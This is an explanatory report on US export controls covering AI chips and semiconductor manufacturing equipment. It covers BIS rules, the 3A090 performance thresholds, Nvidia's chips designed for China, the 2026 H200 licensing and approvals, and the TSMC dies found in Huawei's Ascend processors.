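# US export controls on AI chips and on the machines and subsystems that make them

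## How US export controls reach chips and the machines that make them

US export controls on semiconductors require companies to get a federal license before they send certain chips, and many of the machines that make chips, to China and some other countries. The controls cover the processors that train and run large artificial intelligence models, the memory that sits beside those processors, and much of the factory equipment used to make both. The current rules date from October 2022. Two administrations have since added to them and occasionally removed provisions.

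The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress directed it to control items that could serve threatening military programs, spread weapons of mass destruction or undermine US foreign policy, including on human rights. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover chips as well as items such as sporting shotguns and crop-spraying drones.

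BIS has issued the main chip rules as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments on them. Companies objected to this after the first round. In its second rule on AI chips, BIS (2023) replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts. BIS does not always write its own rules. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted its November 2026 rule.

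### Whether the rules apply at all

An exporter must establish five things: whether the item is subject to the EAR, which classification code it has, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it. The first establishes only jurisdiction. For example, a desk lamp in an Ohio warehouse is subject to the EAR, but its owner can ship it to most of the world without a license.

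The chapter of the regulations on their own scope, BIS's *Part 734*, sets out four main ways for an item to come under US jurisdiction:

- It is in the United States, even if only in transit between two other countries.
- It is of US origin, wherever in the world it is now.
- It is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of controlled US content (the de minimis rule).
- It is foreign-made but is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them (the foreign direct product rules).

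For chips the last two matter most, because so much of the industry is in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

The de minimis threshold is 25 percent of an item's value for China and most other destinations, and 10 percent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Suppose a factory outside the United States builds a $20 million machine for a customer in China. If the machine contains $4 million of controlled US parts, the share is 20 percent and the general rule does not cover it. If it contains $6 million, the share is 30 percent and the seller has to check the rest of the EAR's requirements. Only parts that would need a license for that destination count as controlled, so a machine full of ordinary US hardware can have a controlled share close to zero. The seller calculates the share and keeps the records.

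A percentage test of this kind gives foreign manufacturers a reason to replace American parts until their products fall below the threshold. In some cases, BIS has responded by setting the threshold at zero. For example, certain lithography equipment has no de minimis allowance when it is going to a maker of the most advanced logic chips, unless the country that first exports it already has that equipment on its own control list. Japan added such equipment to its list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

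The foreign direct product rules cover items based on how they were made rather than what they contain. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or a piece of software. The rules also cover goods from a foreign plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of US technology. A chip with no American parts can therefore fall under US law because an American-designed machine etched or tested it. Each rule applies only to particular products going to particular destinations or customers, so a company has to check both conditions.

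US export controls can apply even to products that a foreign company makes outside the United States, as they did to sensors and automotive software that two subsidiaries of the German company Bosch made in Germany. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the subsidiaries used chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers that were direct products of US technology, and their customers included the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei or its affiliates. BIS held that the subsidiaries had needed US licenses and imposed a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026. It attributed the violations in part to a compliance team too small to absorb a rule introduced in 2020.

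### Codes, countries, customers and uses

If an item is subject to the EAR, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first character is a digit for one of ten categories (3 is electronics, 4 is computers), and the second is a letter for one of five groups (A is equipment and components, B is test and production equipment, C is materials, D is software, E is technology). For example, 3A090 covers high-performance chips, 4A090 covers computers that contain them, and 3B001 covers machines for making chips. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and usually need no license.

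The code gives the government's reasons for controlling an item, and a chart shows which destinations require a license for each reason. BIS also sorts countries into groups. The chip rules often use group D:5, which BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* defines as the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Belarus and North Korea. Macau, a Chinese territory, has its own line in the table and is not in D:5, so the rules repeatedly use the phrase "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5". The State Department decides which countries are under embargo, and its decisions carry over into the chip rules. For example, Cambodia left D:5 in February 2026 because the State Department had lifted the arms embargo on the country three months earlier.

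Export controls depend on the buyer as well as the destination. For AI chips, BIS looks at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it treats the Singapore branch of a Beijing company as Chinese. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organizations. Exports to them need a license, which BIS usually refuses. For many of these organizations, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, even EAR99 goods. Some entries also carry a numbered footnote that triggers a special foreign direct product rule, which widens US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods only for those organizations.

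The list has grown unevenly. BIS added 140 entities in December 2024, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, and 143 more during 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier. It then added none in the first half of 2026. BIS has traditionally applied the restrictions only to the names and addresses it lists, so the obvious way around them is to use an unlisted alias or subsidiary. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, sold to Central South CAD Center, an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the list. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know this. In July 2025 the company pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and accepted $140 million in penalties and forfeitures.

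End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. An early example, BIS's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020), requires a license for certain listed goods going to military users or for military purposes in China, Russia or Venezuela. A similar control requires a license for a range of chips and computers, some of them ordinary, if they are for building, running or repairing a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country. These controls usually depend on what the exporter knows, and the EAR counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs in a transaction that should prompt more questions, and added five in October 2023 and eight more in December 2024. An exporter who ships after asking few questions may still be liable, but the government will find this harder to detect and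 prove than an unlicensed shipment of an item that always needs a license.

Since October 2022, the controls have also required US citizens, residents and companies to get a license for some activities that support advanced chip production in China, even where no US item is involved.

Exports that require a license can still go ahead if BIS approves the application, and the chance of approval depends on which review policy BIS applies. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs the facts with no presumption either way. A presumption of approval favors the applicant. In October 2023, BIS applied a presumption of denial to AI chips for Macau and the D:5 countries, and a presumption of approval to most other places where it had begun to require a license. The government can therefore loosen the controls considerably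 without changing which chips need a license, as it did in January 2026, when it moved some advanced chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. License exceptions also let a company ship without a license if it meets stated conditions.

### How a chip is made

Most AI chips begin at a company that owns no factory. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI processors, lays out the circuits with specialized design software and sends the files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The leading one is TSMC in Taiwan. (The software is a point of control too: BIS made clear in December 2024 that a license key for controlled software carries the same code as the software.)

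The foundry starts with a thin disc of silicon, the wafer, and builds the circuit on it in layers. Deposition machines lay down a film, sometimes only a few atoms thick. The wafer then gets a coat of light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto it. Etching machines, which mostly use plasma, an electrically charged gas, cut the pattern into the film underneath. The cycle repeats many times, with cleaning, heating and inspection in between, and an advanced chip can take hundreds of steps and months to finish.

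Lithography largely determines how fine the pattern can be. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers (billionths of a meter). The newest use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometers, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. A factory without these newest machines can still make finer features by repeating lithography and etching on the same layer, but this takes more machine time and produces more defective chips. Such a factory also depends more on its etching and deposition tools.

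After manufacturing, a packaging company or the foundry itself cuts the wafer into separate chips (dies), adds external electrical connections, encloses the dies and tests them. Packaging has become more important for AI processors because the package also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of ordinary working-memory (DRAM) dies joined by thousands of vertical wires called through-silicon vias. The stack sits right beside the processor, so it can supply data much faster than separate memory chips could. Squire Patton Boggs notes that earlier controls focused on processors and left HBM underregulated. BIS added controls on it at the end of 2024.

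### What counts as an advanced-node chip

Several of the end-use controls depend on whether a factory makes "advanced-node integrated circuits". BIS puts a chip in that class if it meets any of these tests:

- for logic chips, which do the computing: a non-planar transistor architecture, or a production technology node of 16/14 nanometers or less;
- for NAND, the memory used for long-term storage: 128 layers or more;
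- for DRAM: a memory cell area below 0.0026 square micrometers, or a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die.

A non-planar transistor rises from the surface of the silicon, usually as a fin, while older designs lie flat. Node names such as "16/14 nanometers" stopped matching any single dimension on the chip long ago and are partly marketing, so BIS defines the term by the figures in a 2016 industry roadmap.

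The DRAM tests are physical measurements. A cell measuring 50 by 50 nanometers has an area of 0.0025 square micrometers, just small enough to count as advanced. A die that stores 16 gigabits counts as advanced under the density test if it is smaller than 80 square millimeters. The density of a stack is its total capacity divided by its footprint, so manufacturers cannot avoid the limit by stacking older dies. A stack of eight dies, each at half the permitted density, has four times the permitted density.

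This definition is based on how a chip is made and has little to do with how powerful it is. A modern phone processor is an advanced-node chip, though it is not suited to training large AI models. BIS uses separate limits for AI chips, based mainly on computing performance. The advanced-node definition matters for exports to chip factories, because a machine or material that could otherwise go to China without a license may need one if the exporter knows it will help make advanced-node chips there.

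### Chips, tools, subsystems and components

Controls can apply at several depths in the supply chain.

| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The finished product of the factory | An AI processor, a stack of high-bandwidth memory |
| Tool | A complete machine that carries out a step of manufacturing | A lithography, etching or deposition machine |
| Subsystem | A working unit inside a tool | A power generator, vacuum pump or gas-flow controller |
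| Component | A piece from which a manufacturer builds a subsystem | A valve, a seal, a circuit board |

The EAR and the trade use different terms. In BIS's glossary, an "end item" is ready for its intended use, and a "component" is useful only together with an end item. A "major component" is an assembled element without which the end item will not work, such as a car's engine, transmission or battery. By that definition, the generator that creates the plasma in an etching machine is a major component, though the trade calls it a subsystem. Blocking the sale of finished tools does not stop a Chinese toolmaker from building its own if it can buy the subsystems. The White House acknowledged this in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for closing loopholes in the controls on subsystems.

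### The declared purpose

The government's stated aim is to slow the modernization of China's armed forces. BIS wrote in 2023 that China wants advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, and the rules also cite weapons design and mass surveillance. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains the aim most fully. It describes "military-civil fusion", a Chinese strategy to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, and links it to the Communist Party's goal of a world-class military by 2049. The controls also cover chipmaking machines because China could otherwise make the chips it cannot buy.

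That reasoning extends the controls well beyond weapons makers. If civilian chip factories also serve the army, the growth of the whole advanced chip industry is a military matter. BIS said in the same rule that an "independent and controllable" Chinese semiconductor industry was a critical factor in China's military plans. A Chinese official would presumably call this economic containment. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also describes an effort to limit Chinese companies' computing power for civilian as well as military purposes. But BIS has described the controls as calibrated to avoid harming ordinary trade and American technological leadership.

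American companies doubted from the start that BIS could manage both. A member of Congress passed on a warning to the agency that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace those that US suppliers could no longer sell. BIS answered that it shared the concern about acting alone and would keep the rules as focused as possible. The task has become more complicated since 2025. By Miller & Chevalier's account, the government has made more use of export controls as a tool of foreign policy, and it has suspended one major rule during trade talks with China.

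### The main rules from 2022 to 2026

- October 7, 2022. BIS creates codes for AI chips, for computers containing them and for certain chipmaking tools. It adds two foreign direct product rules, widens a third and restricts US persons' support for advanced chip production in China.
- October 2023. BIS revises the limits for AI chips and requires licenses for many more countries. On the same day, in BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it adds further tools and extends the tool controls, which already covered China and Macau, to all D:5 countries.
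- December 2, 2024. BIS adds more tools and high-bandwidth memory, along with new foreign direct product rules for equipment made abroad. The 140 additions to the Entity List come out at the same time.
- January 15, 2025. The outgoing Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorts countries into three tiers.
- January 16, 2025. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives foundries and packaging companies new duties to check whose chips they are making.
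- May 13, 2025. The Trump administration announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and in the meantime does not enforce it.
- September 30, 2025. BIS extends the Entity List restrictions to companies that listed entities own by half or more. It suspends the rule less than two months later.
- January 2026. BIS moves some advanced chips for China to case-by-case review, on conditions that include security and testing.
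- November 19, 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect. It requires licenses for chips going to data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies. It also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, although, as Morrison Foerster point out, it keeps the worldwide reach of the direct product rule for AI chips. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

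## The performance limits on AI chips and the 2026 licenses for Nvidia's H200

ECCN 3A090, the Commerce Control List entry for AI chips, sets numerical limits rather than naming products, and companies compare each chip's specifications with those limits. Nvidia has twice designed chips for China that fell just under the limits, and both times BIS then tightened its controls. But in 2026 BIS began to license Nvidia's H200, whose performance is more than three times the main limit.

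### The October 2022 test

The original version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions together. Its computing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, also had to be 4,800 or more.

The score multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes because AI chips can work at different levels of precision. An 8-bit number is less exact than a 16-bit one, but a chip can usually process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second. The score is about the same at either precision, so a company cannot lower it by choosing which speed to quote.

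Nvidia's A100, its main data-center chip at the start of the decade, scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Its successor, the H100, scored 15,832 and had a link speed of 900. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the link cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, an H100 with the link cut to the same speed, followed in 2023. Nvidia also reduced the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI models mostly do not. Both chips kept their full computing power for AI, but neither needed a license under 3A090, which covered only chips that met both the score and link-speed conditions.

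Link speed matters most in training and makes no difference for a job that fits on one chip. A company that trains a large model divides the work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results, so a slow link slows the work. Engineers can avoid part of the delay by overlapping communication with computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its technical report describes how it used this method so that the chips spent little time idle.

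### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from 3A090. BIS had consulted its technical advisory committees, in which industry takes part, and presented the new text partly as a simplification. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but it replaced the old calculations with two measures:

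Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. If a chip supports several precisions, the company uses the one with the highest TPP. The calculation excludes "sparsity", a feature that skips zeros and doubles many of Nvidia's advertised speeds. The applicable die area is the total area of the logic dies with non-planar transistors, in square millimeters.

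For data-center chips, BIS controls anything that fits at least one row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Paragraph b covers weaker chips, and BIS created a license exception for them, Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter tells BIS about a planned sale to China 25 days ahead and can ship without a license if the agency does not object. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those on gaming cards, fall under 3A090 only if their TPP is 4,800 or more.

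Without the density measure, a seller could avoid the limit on total performance by dividing a powerful chip into small ones and selling them together. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800. But it would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would be 19.4, the same as the whole chip's, and it would still fall under 3A090.a. A tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,583 and, on paper, fall under neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

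The density limits also determine the best data-center chip that a company can sell outside 3A090, which in practice is one very large die with a TPP slightly under 2,400. A chip with a TPP just below 4,800 needs 3,000 square millimeters of silicon to keep its density under 1.6. The largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is a little over 850 square millimeters, so the designer would need to join four large dies to make one fairly weak product. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 only has to keep its density under 3.2, which takes 750 square millimeters and so fits on a single die.

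Nvidia's H20 is almost exactly that chip. It uses the H100's 814-square-millimeter die with much of the computing circuitry switched off. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is 2.9. Density is TPP divided by the area of the whole die, including the disabled part, so switching circuits off lowers the density as well as the TPP.

The next table applies the three sets of limits to Nvidia chips. The TPP figures are based on Nvidia's speeds without sparsity. For the H100, 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second times 8 gives 15,832. Bandwidths are in gigabytes per second, and the last column refers to the ceilings in the January 2026 licensing policy.

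| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | 2022 test | 2023 limits | 2026 ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 600 | Over | 3A090.a | Under |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 400 | Under | 3A090.a | Under |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 | Over | 3A090.a | Under |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 400 | Under | 3A090.a | Under |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 | Under | Under | Under |
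| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 | Over | 3A090.a | Under |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | 1,800 | Over | 3A090.a | Over |

The B200's density here assumes that each of its two dies measures about 800 square millimeters. Every chip in this table that the 2023 rule covers exceeds both limits of 3A090.a, the one on TPP alone and the one on density. The A800 and H800 needed licenses sooner than Nvidia had expected, because the government told the company in late October 2023 to comply immediately instead of on the general effective date of November 17.

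### Why the H20 was better than its score

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, so it can move data between its memory and processor faster. Nvidia could add bandwidth without exceeding the TPP or density limits because neither measure accounts for memory.

Memory bandwidth often determines how fast a chip can generate text with a language model. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, enough for at most 48 tokens per second for a single user. The H20's limit is 57 and the H200's is 69. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token, generating 57 tokens per second takes 8 trillion operations per second, less than 3 percent of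 what the H20 can do.

This example favors the H20. Computing speed matters more when a company serves many users together, because it can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. Processing a long prompt and most training also depend mainly on computing speed, and for that work the H100 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 on paper. But companies now use much of their computing to run models, including during training, when a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. A limit based only on arithmetic speed doesn't accurately reflect how useful a chip is for running models.

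On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS imposed the requirement by letter, which binds only the companies that receive one, and did not change the text of 3A090. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. It then prepared a graphics card for China, the RTX 6000D, with cheaper memory. Intel had told Chinese customers that the new limit on memory bandwidth was 1,400 gigabytes per second, and press reports in August 2025 put the new card's bandwidth at 1,398.

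By then the US government had reversed its position on the H20. Nvidia announced in July that the government had promised it licenses, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. Lawyers quickly objected because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge fees for license applications. Nvidia told investors at the end of August that the government had not published any regulation implementing the arrangement.

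Few H20 sales followed. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million worth, a tiny share of its revenue.

### The January 2026 policy

Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into a rule in January 2026. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that BIS would now review case by case. Both chips still fall under 3A090.a and need a license.

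The policy limits TPP to below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth to below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes in detail. BIS made memory bandwidth part of a published test for complete AI chips nine months after the H20 letter. It already had a separate control on high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to fit that chip, much as it set the 2022 limits at or just below the A100's specifications. The B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both limits. A House committee voted in January 2026 to ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, as Bloomberg's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported.

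An exporter also has to certify that it meets a number of conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter reports how many it has sold there.
- Filling the Chinese order will not delay any American one or take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for US customers.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau do not exceed 50 percent of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
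- No military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or reach them remotely, and no party to the sale is on BIS's restricted lists.
- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter names any intended remote users in countries of concern.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before each shipment and confirms that they perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial ties to the exporter or the user.

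Because a chip must already be on sale to qualify for case-by-case review, Nvidia could not get that review for a new chip designed for China, as the A800 and H20 were. Half of a B200, for instance, would not qualify, even though its TPP of 18,000 and memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second would be comfortably under both ceilings. The volume condition limits China and Macau to 50 percent of the number of chips that US customers have received, or a third of the combined total. If US customers have received a million H200s, China and Macau can have 500,000.

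The conditions on use are weaker than those on performance. An outside laboratory checks the chip's performance, but once the chip is in China, BIS depends on the exporter's certification and the buyer's screening. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns exporters that a customer's written assurance may not protect them if other facts point to a violation. This gives careful exporters a reason to investigate, but it doesn't put BIS inspectors in Chinese data centers. The firm also considers the provisions on remote users a significant departure, because BIS had long held that using a computer over the internet was not in itself an export.

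Case-by-case review covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from third countries to China and for shipments to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could therefore get H200s approved more easily for Beijing than for a subsidiary in Singapore.

The limit to direct exports also lets the government collect money. On January 14, 2026, the White House imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of chips in the same performance range, under a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. It exempted chips for US data centers, research, startups, the public sector and several other domestic uses. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip for China has to enter the United States for testing, and the importer pays the tariff when it enters. Trump first described the 25 percent as a share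 of the revenue from H200 sales. Charging it as an import duty at least avoids the most obvious conflict with the constitutional ban on export taxes.

### What BIS approved

BIS normally keeps licensing decisions secret. It said in 2023 that the law requires it to withhold such information unless disclosure is in the national interest, with an exception for certain requests by congressional committees. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his own powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish records on the AI chip licenses. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

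Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives quantities for the best-known buyers, including their subsidiaries:

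| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |

These add up to 572,000 chips, about two thirds of the total.

The committee objected that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. According to Inquisitr, some buyers were added to that list only after BIS had approved their licenses. The list is separate from BIS's lists of restricted parties, so a company can appear on it without breaking the January conditions. Still, BIS justifies the chip controls by the blurred line between civilian and military industry in China, which is hard to reconcile with approving companies that the Defense Department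 considers part of that problem. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some of its sales.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### What China let in

In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The BIS tables, dated May 11, mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler spoke of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

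By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors, while American supporters of the sales hope to keep those companies dependent on US chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Chinese officials told several large companies in July that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favor domestic processors for running the models. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August and that the United States had cleared each of them to buy up to 100,000, more than the 75,000 Nvidia chips in the May tables.

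Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland and told them they could ship to Hong Kong. This satisfies both US and Chinese rules. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a license for China can cover it, but the territory has its own customs border with the mainland. However, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong cannot supply enough power to run the chips.

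About 600,000 H200s were waiting there by early November, according to two people cited in the AsiaOne story. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling. The estimate of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with other figures. At least 300,000 of the chips that BIS had approved by May 11 were AMD's, which left at most about 580,000 for Nvidia, so a stockpile of 600,000 would probably have needed further licenses. Nvidia also reported only $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips of the H200's generation for the quarter that ended on October 25. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Nvidia may have booked some of the sales in another quarter or not yet booked them, or the estimate may be too high.

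Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had included none in its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Prices on the mainland suggest that buyers still wanted H200s. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier, according to one person cited in the AsiaOne story. Several hundred thousand of the chips were apparently sitting across the border, so China's import limits probably did more than US licensing to keep that price up. Servers with Blackwell chips, which BIS does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

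Chinese companies have also turned to chips that comply with the US limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. 3A090 applies to each chip individually and doesn't limit how many a company can buy. If each card had a TPP of 2,000, three million of them would have the same total theoretical computing power as 380,000 H200s. Graphics cards usually lack the fast links of data-center chips, so they would be much less useful for training a large model. But many smaller models can run on one or a few cards.

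## The TSMC chips found in Huawei processors and the rules for foundries

A license requirement based on performance works only if the exporter knows how a chip performs, and a foundry often doesn't. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US rules, but it later made millions of dies that ended up in Huawei's AI processors.

### The dies in the Ascend processors

TSMC made the original version of Huawei's Ascend 910 AI processor, released in 2019. According to early reports, the Chinese foundry SMIC made the next version, the 910B. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart, found a TSMC die inside a 910B.

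According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order seemed to match the die. Sophgo said it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei. It also gave TSMC a report meant to show that it had played no part in any diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. BIS still put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. In an August 2026 letter to BIS, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), called Sophgo a front company for Huawei.

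There are two main estimates of how many dies Huawei got. US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 2.9 million, from wafers worth about $500 million, or about $170 per die, as Crypto News Navigator reported. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two such dies, so these estimates would be enough for about 1 million to 1.45 million 910Cs.

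TechInsights also found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). SemiAnalysis believes Huawei could keep up its output through 2024 and 2025, while SMIC was still adding capacity, because it had this stock of dies. TSMC's halt in shipments therefore came too late to have much immediate effect on Huawei.

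The Select Committee wrote that TSMC faced a potential penalty of $1 billion. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, which would be $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. The penalty was still only a possibility in August 2026, nearly two years after the discovery. TSMC has also cut ties with other customers over similar concerns.

TSMC said in 2024 that it had complied with the rules and had contacted the Commerce Department on its own initiative, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. If the US account is right, Sophgo deceived TSMC. But the government can impose a civil penalty without proving that a company knew about the violation. The chip also closely resembled the Ascend 910 that TSMC had once made for Huawei, so TSMC had a better chance than most foundries of recognizing it.

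### What a foundry can see

A foundry receives a layout file, which describes the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. It knows the manufacturing process and the die size, but it can't easily work out the chip's computing speed from the layout. BIS (2025) noted that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyze the file to find this out. The foundry also may not see the finished product, because it may ship bare dies to another company that combines several of them in one package and adds high-bandwidth memory.

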